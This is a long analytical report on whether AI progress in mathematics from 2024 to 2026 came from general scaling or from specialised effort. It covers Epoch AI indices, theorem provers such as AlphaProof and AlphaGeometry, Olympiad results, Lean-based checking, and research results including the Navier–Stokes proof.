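Epoch AI's indices make the comparison possible. The general index combines many benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on each one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

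*C* is the model's capability (the index itself), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three from the scores of many models, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

For the mathematics index, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates *C* from mathematics benchmarks alone. It does the same for software engineering. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160.

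In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* reported that, in most generations, Claude models had done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general level implied. The gap in mathematics seemed to be closing, and was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In September, GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile, with a mathematics index four points above its general index and a software index two points below it. Its software index was also three points below Claude Fable 5.1's.

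A few points make more difference on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a steep slope of 0.21, three more points raise an expected score from 50% to 65%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, they raise it only to 56%. Epoch AI found that the best general score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so three points equal about 11 weeks of progress and four points about 15.

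Gaps this small are close to the limit of what the indices can measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's general index runs from 159.3 to 165.8, and the mathematics and software indices use fewer benchmarks, sometimes only two. Rankings also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), another company that tests models, put GPT-6 Astra in the lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. A pattern that lasts through several generations, as Claude's did, is better evidence than any single gap. But Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and the index can't distinguish the resulting gains from real ability.

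General improvement could explain much of Claude's recent jump in mathematics, though the scores alone can't rule out extra mathematical training at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 solved less than 10% of FrontierMath Tier 4, and by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 solved 88%, as The Decoder reports. Claude's general index also rose by 12.5 points between those two models, almost 11 months' progress at the usual pace in less than seven months. Opus 4.5's mathematics score wasn't far behind for its general level, since GPT-5 Pro had nearly the same general index and solved only 13%. Epoch AI also repaired the test between the two Claude results, which inflates the increase.

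The comparison suggests that differences in emphasis between companies account for a few months of progress at most, but it can't measure the effect of any emphasis they share. If every company doubled its mathematical training and all their models improved equally, mathematics benchmarks would look easier and no model would stand out. Epoch AI also scales the mathematics index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so comparing the two indexes can't show whether mathematics has improved faster than other abilities. Developers as different as Google, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute have all trained models on selected mathematical text, so a shared emphasis is likely, and it could account for much more than a few months of progress.

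### Emphasis or a separate bet?

Someone who thinks that AI needed no separate bet on mathematics can accept most of this evidence. Developers always have to choose their training data, and mathematics isn't the only subject they select for. Zhao and colleagues report that code typically makes up 10% to 30% of a general-purpose model's pretraining data, but it would be odd to call every such model a separate bet on programming. On this view, filtering web pages for formulas is an ordinary part of preparing training data.

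This is a good reply, but it can be taken too far. If any amount of mathematical data counts as ordinary, no evidence about data could count against the claim. The claim would also be much weaker than it sounds, because "scaling and post-training did it" suggests that models got better at mathematics without anyone having to work on it in particular. The experiments with and without mathematical text are good evidence against that.

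One reasonable distinction is between adjusting the training of a general model and building something useful only for mathematics. A developer who adds mathematical pages to the training data, cleans up the formulas and includes competition problems among many other exercises is emphasizing mathematics. Developers do the same kind of work for code, and the resulting model can still do everything else. A model meant only for mathematics, or a method that would be useless elsewhere, is a separate effort.

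By this standard, NVIDIA's collection counts as emphasis. Its developers describe the extraction method as suitable for any subject, and training on the text also improved models' programming and general knowledge. *Limite 1B* is a separate bet, as are systems built only for proving theorems. Minerva is also a separate bet, because Google turned a general model into a specialist, although developers of general models can use the same kind of data.

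OpenAI's MathGen team is harder to classify. A company that employs a team to work on mathematics is investing in mathematics, even if the team deliberately looks for methods that work elsewhere. If those methods become part of the standard pipeline, later models can benefit without further investment in mathematics, and so can competitors who work out how to copy them. Claude's progress may be an example. Its developers appear to have prioritized software for several generations, and Claude caught up in mathematics anyway, but others had already shown that training on checked mathematics problems works.

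## Were separate theorem-proving systems needed?

Systems built only to prove theorems are the clearest examples of a separate effort aimed specifically at mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, when general language models were still poor at writing proofs. General models reached gold a year later, but this order doesn't show that they needed the specialised systems.

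### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean one tactic at a time. Its network has only 3 billion parameters. Google DeepMind pretrained it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, fine-tuned it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in mathlib, Lean's main library, and then applied reinforcement learning. The general pipeline follows much the same order, but AlphaProof's training material was almost entirely technical.

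Because people had written very few problems in Lean, Google DeepMind fine-tuned its general model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, starting from about 2,500 that experts had translated by hand. Gemini turned about 1 million problems into 80 million Lean statements. With one attempt at each of 50 Olympiad problems, the translation process got 60% right, but only 33% in combinatorics. Mistranslations did little harm in training, as with Codex's translations in 2022, and AlphaProof could also learn by disproving false statements.

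At each point in a proof, the network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program then tries the tactic with the highest value of, in simplified form,

*Q* + *c* × *p* × √*N* / (*n* + 1)

*Q* is higher when fewer steps seem to remain, and *p* is the probability the network assigned to the tactic. *N* is the number of times the search has tried any tactic at this point, *n* is the number of times it has tried this one, and *c* sets how much it explores. Suppose *N* is 100. If the search has tried a tactic with a *p* of 0.6 80 times, the second term adds 0.07*c* to that tactic's score. If it has tried another with a *p* of 0.1 only 4 times, the term adds 0.20*c*. The search therefore picks the second tactic over the first unless the first has a *Q* at least about 0.13*c* higher.

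AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into two, only the longer branch counts. If the two parts need 3 and 7 more steps, the total is −8, with one point lost for the split and seven for the longer branch. This encourages AlphaProof to divide a proof into parts of similar difficulty. Lean checks each result, and the network trains on the successful proofs and disproofs. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI processor), and translating the problems took about 100,000 more.

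For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while answering. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible lemmas, for AlphaProof to train on. On past Olympiad problems other than geometry, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes on one TPU per problem, and 43.7% with 12 hours. It solved 58.3% with an average of 500 TPU-days of training on variants per problem. Much of AlphaProof's success therefore came from a very large amount of test-time compute.

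### AlphaGeometry

Mathlib lacked much of what Olympiad geometry needs, so Google DeepMind had a separate system for geometry, AlphaGeometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented the system, which combines a language model with a deduction engine. The engine is a conventional program that applies fixed rules of geometry to the given facts until it can derive nothing new.

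Suppose a triangle *ABC* has *AB* = *AC*, and the task is to prove that the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. If the engine can't find a proof, the language model generates an extra point, such as the midpoint *D* of *BC*. The triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three pairs of equal sides, so they are congruent and the angles at *B* and *C* are equal. The engine can make these deductions itself, but it has no rule for choosing *D* from the infinitely many possible points.

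The language model learned to suggest points without training on human proofs. A program generated random figures, the engine deduced whatever it could, and the program traced back which points each conclusion needed. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9% of which used an added point.

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 past Olympiad problems. The engine alone solved 14. It solved 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, 18 with hand-written rules for adding points, and 25 with the specially trained language model. GPT-4, a leading general model at the time, solved none alone and added only one to the engine's total, while the specially trained model added 11.

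Later work makes the trained model look less essential. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the 30 problems without a language model, partly by turning geometry into polynomial equations. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25, and that choosing them by simple rules solved 28. Differences in the engines and the amount of searching may explain part of these results, but conventional deduction and search evidently accounted for much of the success.

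General progress in AI was already making the specialised AlphaGeometry system better. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new version used a language model based on Gemini and an engine more than 300 times faster. It solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for the original AlphaGeometry. Gemini also translated 33 of 44 problems from English into the system's geometry language, given a few dozen examples in its prompt.

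### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects instead of proofs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, a language model writes variations on a computer program, and a separate piece of code, the evaluator, runs and scores each one. The language model then writes variations on some of the best programs.

For example, how many 1s can a 3 × 3 grid contain if no four of them may form the corners of a rectangle? The answer is six, as in this grid:

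1 1 0

0 1 1

1 0 1

An evaluator for this problem would reject any grid with a rectangle and count the 1s in the others. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies a method modelled on AlphaEvolve to larger problems of this type. Often the evolving program searches for good grids instead of writing one down itself, which takes much less computation than asking a language model for each grid.

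This method can show that six 1s are possible, but proving that seven are impossible takes a separate argument. It uses existing language models without training them on the problem. Someone has to write an evaluator for each new problem, but otherwise AlphaEvolve is a general model with a scaffold and a lot of test-time compute. It is much less specialized for mathematics than AlphaProof.

### The Olympiad from 2024 to 2026

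The Olympiad is the best place to compare the two approaches because it has new problems each year and a constant marking scale. The table covers the main AI entries whose design is at least partly public.

| Entry | Score out of 42 | General part | Specialised part | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 | Gemini, for variants and possible answers | Lean prover, geometry engine | Detailed papers |
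| OpenAI, 2025 | 35 | Experimental reasoning model | No mathematical tools; training undisclosed | Proofs |
| Google Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | Advanced version of Gemini | No formal language | Proofs |
| Harmonic's Aristotle, 2025 | Gold level | Informal reasoning | Trained Lean proof search | Paper, public access |
| Xiaohongshu, 2026 | 42 | Branch of the dots3-note model | Program for writing and improving proofs | Weights of a related version |
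| Huawei, 2026 | 42 | openPangu 2.0 Pro | Agent system with tools | Base model |
| NVIDIA, 2026 | 30 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Two versions trained on proofs | Models, data and code |

AlphaProof needed a lot of help in 2024. Experts translated its five problems into Lean by hand. Several problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini suggested hundreds of possible answers and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then solved three problems, each after two or three days of training on variants of that problem. One was the year's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. With AlphaGeometry 2's solution to the geometry problem, Google DeepMind's total was one point short of gold.

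In 2025 OpenAI's model and Deep Think both read the problems and answered them in ordinary language, so they needed neither expert translators nor Lean. Official graders marked Google's proofs (Google DeepMind, 2025), while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its own. General models had overtaken the previous year's specialised systems. Hubert and colleagues' paper on AlphaProof, published that November, still describes the Olympiad as beyond current language models.

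General models had succeeded, but specialised systems based on Lean still worked and had improved too. Harmonic, a company that develops AI for mathematics, reached gold-medal standard with Aristotle. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Aristotle combines a language model fine-tuned for proof search with a tree search and a separate process for informal reasoning. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which outlines a proof and then refines it, also competed.

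The first perfect Olympiad scores came in July 2026, from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu's score to the model dots-note-3.0. But *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (van Weelie, 2026) explains that the company had put a branch of the model inside a program that wrote proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. The related model it later released is clearly general. It accepts text, images, video and audio, and Xiaohongshu designed it for long everyday tasks. By mid-August the company had not published its promised technical report, so outsiders could not tell how much mathematical training the branch had received.

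Even less is public about Huawei's system. 0dev's *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a short report on a minor site, describes it as a group of tools and agents built on the open model openPangu 2.0 Pro.

Perfect scores were soon achieved without a secret system. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports an informal test, described on LinkedIn by the investor Deedy Das, in which he gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and all four scored 42. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful test, in which other models audited the proofs and three former medallists reviewed the audits. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in Anthropic's ordinary coding agent. A more elaborate scaffold raised the score of a weaker model, GLM 5.2,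 from 20.7 points to 32.0, but the weaker models never solved Problem 3 in 18 runs with either the scaffold or the ordinary agent. A general model that anyone could use had therefore done better than every AI system of the previous year, specialised or not.

### An open recipe without Lean

NVIDIA's entry scored lower but is more useful for explaining the progress, because Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, released nearly everything needed to repeat it. They made two specialised versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters. They trained one on about 415,000 examples of writing, correcting and grading proofs, a set that began with solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They trained the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems, with a language model as the grader.

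In the competition, the general version and the two specialised ones wrote 384 proofs for each problem. The specialised versions then graded every proof 16 times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 grades were perfect. If none passed, the models revised the best ones, for up to eight rounds. The run used 2.3 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours. The system scored 30 points, one more than gold required, without Lean or any other tool.

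Moshkov and colleagues also tested each version by itself on 30 problems worth 210 points. Each one wrote, graded and revised its own proofs. The general version scored 162, the version trained on examples 165, and the version trained by reinforcement learning 180. All three together scored 188, though with more computation. So extra training on proofs helped, but the general model, which had also trained on some mathematics, already had most of the ability.

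The method of grading and revising came mostly from DeepSeekMath-V2. NVIDIA's result is further evidence that Olympiad mathematics doesn't need specialised provers. It is weaker evidence that Olympiad mathematics needs no work specific to mathematics, because NVIDIA used thousands of selected problems and two specialised versions.

### General models that write Lean

General models can now also do the specialised provers' job. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes a Lean proof and another reviews it. The first copy can consult lemmas from earlier accepted proofs. A program called Comparator checks that the proof is valid, uses only permitted axioms, and proves exactly the theorem that was set. The system solved all six problems from the 2026 Olympiad in Lean, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's ordinary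 coding tool, Codex.

It also solved all 672 problems in the Lean version of PutnamBench, a collection from an American undergraduate competition. Harmonic's system had done the same. These are old problems, and many solutions are public, so Lean-Eval, a set of research-level theorems, is a more informative comparison:

| System | Theorems proved, out of 304 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' program | 251 |
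| AxiomProver | 246 |
| Tau | 200 |
| Aristotle | 162 |
| Seed-Prover | 156 |
| GPT-5.6, OpenAI's official result | 112 |

With an elaborate scaffold, the general model narrowly beat the best specialised prover, but without it the model did worse than all the specialised provers. The systems didn't have equal computation, and some entries may be older than others. On 100 of the theorems, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex solved 34 in about 30 hours and then stopped making progress. With the scaffold, it had solved 63 after 150 hours.

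In a smaller test on 50 PutnamBench problems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3 when it had to write the proofs without running Lean. In Codex, where it could run its proofs and correct the errors, it solved 46, and with the full program it solved all 50. Kimi K3 solved 1 problem alone, 4 in Codex and 47 with the full program. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call these results provisional, but the differences are very large. A general model can prove theorems without being a specialised prover, but it needs a proof assistant to find where its proofs fail.

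This scaffold is mostly general by the standard used earlier to distinguish emphasis from a separate bet. The same reviewing process earned full marks on the 2026 physics and programming Olympiads, and only the lemma collection and Comparator are specific to formal proof. Specialised systems have also moved towards general models, so the two approaches are no longer clearly separate. For example, Aleph Prover, which solved 668 of the PutnamBench problems, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to plan and check proofs.

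Translation into formal language has followed a similar course. In 2022 OpenAI's Codex model translated a quarter of a sample of competition problems perfectly. In 2024 AlphaProof's specially trained translator got 60% of its Olympiad test right. By 2026 a general Claude model could formalize the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The formal statement can still fail to match the original problem, so *Magenta* (2026), a system that pairs ordinary reasoning with Lean, has a language model compare the two versions and reject a formal proof that leaves out part of the informal argument. This makes mistakes less likely, but the check again depends on a model that can be wrong.

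### What exact checking is worth

The best argument for the specialised programme is that Lean gives an exact reward. Without one, model graders can give proofs too much credit, as NVIDIA's results show. During the competition, NVIDIA's model graders estimated a total of about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where all these models gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each.

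In a test on 300 proofs, NVIDIA's system accepted only about 1% of the incorrect proofs, but it also rejected 81% of the correct ones. If it had accepted proofs with 14 perfect grades out of 16, it would have rejected 59% of the correct proofs and accepted 17% of the incorrect ones. These figures are approximate because the jury of models decided which proofs were correct. One proof got perfect grades from all three versions of the model, although a counterexample showed that its conclusion was false. More grading by similar models doesn't help with errors that they all miss. Lean would have rejected the proof, and reinforcement learning with Lean as the verifier would never have rewarded it.

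Exact checking also matters more as proofs get longer. A person can mark an Olympiad solution in minutes, but may need months to check a long research proof. A proof assistant checked AlphaProof's proofs, so its developers needed no expert to do it, and anyone can rerun the check. This is a good reason to use a proof assistant, but a general model can use one too, so it doesn't show that a separate system was needed.

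Supporters of specialised systems can also argue that developers of general models borrowed ideas from these systems. GPT-f was trained on its own checked proofs in 2020, long before reasoning models were trained in a similar way. Researchers also moved between the programmes. Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart, who wrote Google's announcement of Deep Think's gold medal, had worked on AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof respectively, and something they learned there was very likely useful for Deep Think. But the idea of training on checked attempts could also have come from outside mathematics, from game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which AlphaProof copied. No company has published enough about its training to show how much general models draw on work on provers, so the claim is plausible but unproven.

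### The neuro-symbolic argument

AlphaGeometry is a neuro-symbolic system, which combines a neural network with a program that follows explicit logical rules. Some people argue that reliable mathematics needs such a combination, because a neural network can guess a good next step but can't guarantee that it is valid. GPT-4's score of zero without the deduction engine was good evidence for this in 2024. Researchers still build such systems. The Star's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026) reports on one called TongGeometry, which also invents problems. Three of its problems appeared in a Chinese team-selection exam and a top US Olympiad in 2024.

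OpenAI's model, Deep Think and NVIDIA's system all reached gold without a symbolic component. A neural network can evidently carry out long, valid reasoning by itself, so the strong version of the argument is wrong. A weaker version is easier to defend, because a model that writes Lean and reads the error messages is also a neural network working with a program that follows logical rules. This combination raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 3 problems to 46.

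AlphaGeometry's engine did nearly all the deduction, and the network only suggested points to add to the diagram. In the newer systems, the general model plans the argument and writes the steps, while Lean checks them and fills in routine details. But general models still rely on Lean and mathlib, which specialists in formal mathematics built. So even if nobody had needed to train a specialised prover, formal proof by AI would still have depended on years of work specific to mathematics.

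### Harmonic and Axiom

Companies that specialize in formal mathematics have moved beyond competitions. Harmonic offers Aristotle to the public through a programming interface. Axiom's AxiomProver solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, and the company has released the proofs but not a full description of the system. Axiom has also published Lean versions of the 2026 Olympiad problems, which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Aristotle and AxiomProver have both formalized solutions to open problems posed by Erdős. It also lists Leanstral, an open agent from the French company Mistral for formalizing current research.

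The open-source agent Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12 Putnam problems, so good competition results no longer distinguish a specialised company. AxiomProver's results on Lean-Eval are better evidence that specialisation still has some value. It proved 246 theorems there, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 did without a special scaffold.

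## What do the research results of 2026 say about the cause?

In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, and how they solved them is evidence about what caused the progress. If a single copy of a model finds a proof with little compute, the result is mostly due to its training. Test-time compute matters more if the proof takes thousands of copies working for days, and human guidance matters more if a mathematician directs the work.

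| Result | Model | Test-time compute | Scaffold | Human part | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, February | OpenAI model still in training | Not stated | Back-and-forth with ChatGPT | Suggested retries, picked attempts | About 5 of 10 problems |
| Unit distance, May | General OpenAI model | Success rate charted afterwards | None | Chose the problem, edited the text | Not stated |
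| Ten results, August | Early version of Astra | About $2,000 for all ten | Not stated | Prepared the manuscripts | Not stated |
| Zeta zeros, August | Research version of Claude | 31 million tokens | About 60 subagents | Encouragement | About 650 ideas |
| Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI model still in training | 130 billion tokens | About 10,000 agents | Moved agents and shared their results | No count given |
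| 372 results, October | Internal OpenAI model | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro each | A standard procedure | Chose the problems | About 3,600 problems |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | Not stated | Not stated | Alpöge guided the approach | Not stated |

### First Proof in February

First Proof's opening round used ten lemmas, smaller theorems used to prove larger ones, from its team's unreleased papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that anyone, including AI companies, had a week to prove them. In the team's own tests, the best public models solved two. The Sociable names GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink among the systems tested and says they confidently produced proofs for all ten.

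Amateurs and professional mathematicians then built scaffolds in which several models checked one another's work, but these solved only one more problem. An internal OpenAI model solved about five, and Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved about six, though experts disagree about one of those. Scaffolds around public models therefore closed little of the gap with the companies' systems. Scientific American suggests that the companies may have had better unreleased models, better scaffolds or undisclosed help from mathematicians.

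OpenAI's account supports better models as the cause. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the researcher James Lee explains that the model was still in training, with a focus on rigour and on thinking for many hours at a time. It solved two of the problems at first and, by OpenAI's estimate, at least three more as training continued. For example, it solved problem 4 two days after problem 6. Because the problems stayed the same while the model changed, this is fairly direct evidence that training improved its ability to do research mathematics.

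OpenAI's attempt was not a controlled experiment. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising. They asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts at some problems. The Sociable notes that the rules barred people from contributing mathematical ideas, and pointing a model back to a promising strategy comes close to that. OpenAI at first believed that the model had solved problem 2, but later concluded that the proof was wrong.

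For the next round, First Proof required companies to let its team prompt the models directly. GPT-6 Astra's score of 7 out of 10 in October, with no human input, is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's 5 in February.

### The unit-distance disproof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a much finer grid with carefully chosen spacing does slightly better. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than that. For any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* was large enough.

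OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture by constructing arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart, for a fixed positive δ. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, doubling the number of points multiplies the number of such pairs by about 2.02, while under Erdős's conjecture the factor would approach 2.

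A grid point can be written as *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced numbers of this form with more complicated number systems, in which many more differences between numbers have length one. It placed the points in a high-dimensional lattice built from such a system and projected them onto the plane.

OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. It had no special training in mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies. OpenAI gave it this problem as part of a collection of Erdős problems. Alon, Bloom and colleagues write in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and that people then used Codex to improve the writing.

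This is the clearest case of a trained model solving a famous problem by itself. Test-time compute still played a part, since the model wrote hundreds of pages, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. OpenAI later charted how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. But OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so the success rate is weak evidence of how models would do on other open problems.

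The mathematicians who checked the proof also considered why people had missed it. Thomas Bloom thought someone would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, see promise in generalising the old grid, and know the relevant number theory to find it, and few people were likely to do all four.

Timothy Gowers proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the AI's proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the best known construction, and to try number systems of increasing size. He guessed the full list would be fairly short. Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the experts who worked on the AI's proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one.

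These explanations fit the general pipeline well, since a model with wide knowledge and a long chain of thought can spend time exploring an unpromising idea. They also suggest that the model had an advantage on this kind of problem. Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he expected a proof of the conjecture would have needed a major new idea.

### Ten results for $2,000

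On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems where, it said, there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. They include the first proof that non-sofic groups exist, which answers a central question in group theory, and new upper limits on how densely spheres can fill a high-dimensional space. An internal version of Astra found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean.

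Readers disagreed about the cost. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to be less than $2,000 per problem. Forbes, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, took $2,000 to be the cost of all ten. The announcement's wording supports Forbes. It gives roughly $2,000 as the price of the "total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems", which is about $200 per problem.

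At that price, the results can't have depended on enormous numbers of agents, so they are good evidence that the trained model was responsible. But the figure covers only finding the solutions, not writing the manuscripts or the Lean proofs. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. If the model had failed on nine problems for every one it solved, at the same cost per attempt, each result would have cost about $2,000. That would still be cheap, but the model would look much less reliable.

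### Claude and the zeros of the zeta function

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the important zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. These zeros determine how prime numbers are distributed. Before August 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on the line. According to an unusually detailed report from Anthropic, an unreleased research version of Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

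Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they found the new bound while trying. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens.

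Sumner's messages contained no mathematics and were mostly variants of "keep going", but they did keep the work going after a mathematician might have given up. Claude chose the subagents' tasks. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of a subagent that worked for three and a half hours. The subagent found that Claude's idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested.

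The result appears to be due to the trained model and a moderate amount of test-time compute. The first session failed and the second succeeded with deeper work by subagents, so the extra computation probably helped. Claude also depended on published work, combining recent papers on the zeros with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. But TechSpot reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard thought the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that this result seemed to provide one.

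### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can grow without limit in a finite time, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches as it speeds up.

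OpenAI had started training the model on 28 August. On 1 September it set groups of agents to work on all the still-open Millennium problems and a few others. It asked some of the Navier–Stokes groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it.

Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that a flow without viscosity can blow up even with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to share each group's best ideas with the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

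About 10,000 agents worked on the successful attempt and used about 130 billion tokens, an average of about 13 million each. Executives said it cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens used for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes proof would cost $6.5 million, and Claude's work on the zeta function about $1,550.

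This is the best evidence in the group for test-time compute, but it doesn't show how many agents the proof needed, because nobody has published a run with 100 agents. The model was new and still improving during the run, so its training is also part of the explanation, and nobody has published a run with 10,000 copies of an older model for comparison. The staff also contributed by deciding which problem deserved the computation and when to share results, although the ideas they passed between groups came from the agents.

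### Did unpublished human ideas enter?

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems for about a year. Scientific American reports that they used an approach by the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, with help from language models. On 15 August they proved that a flow without viscosity can blow up under an outside force. OpenAI started its own project after hearing rumours that people had solved two Millennium problems. It later connected those rumours to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

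The rumours were, in Gowers's terms, a short but valuable hint, because they made it more likely that a solution was within reach. OpenAI may not have learned from them what the answer was, since it assigned agents to both possible answers.

Buckmaster also suspected a more direct influence. He had put drafts from the whole project into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In a statement that Willison quotes, he said OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether the model had been trained on his sessions.

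OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. It says the proofs differ significantly and the two teams solved different versions of the problem without viscosity. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI says that Buckmaster's prompts in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. It "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

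Copying is unlikely because the results differ, but outsiders can't check whether a few unpublished ideas influenced the training. The agents did have access to published human ideas through a stored copy of the internet. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore good evidence of what a large group of agents can do with existing research, but weaker evidence that they could have done it without the hint.

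### The 372 results and the failures

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It linked the model's description to its Navier–Stokes announcement, so the model was probably the same one or a later version. This time OpenAI also reported how many problems the model had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the number as about 4,000, a success rate of about 9%.

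OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, so the rate for complete solutions is lower, at about 6% of the problems attempted. The model solved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

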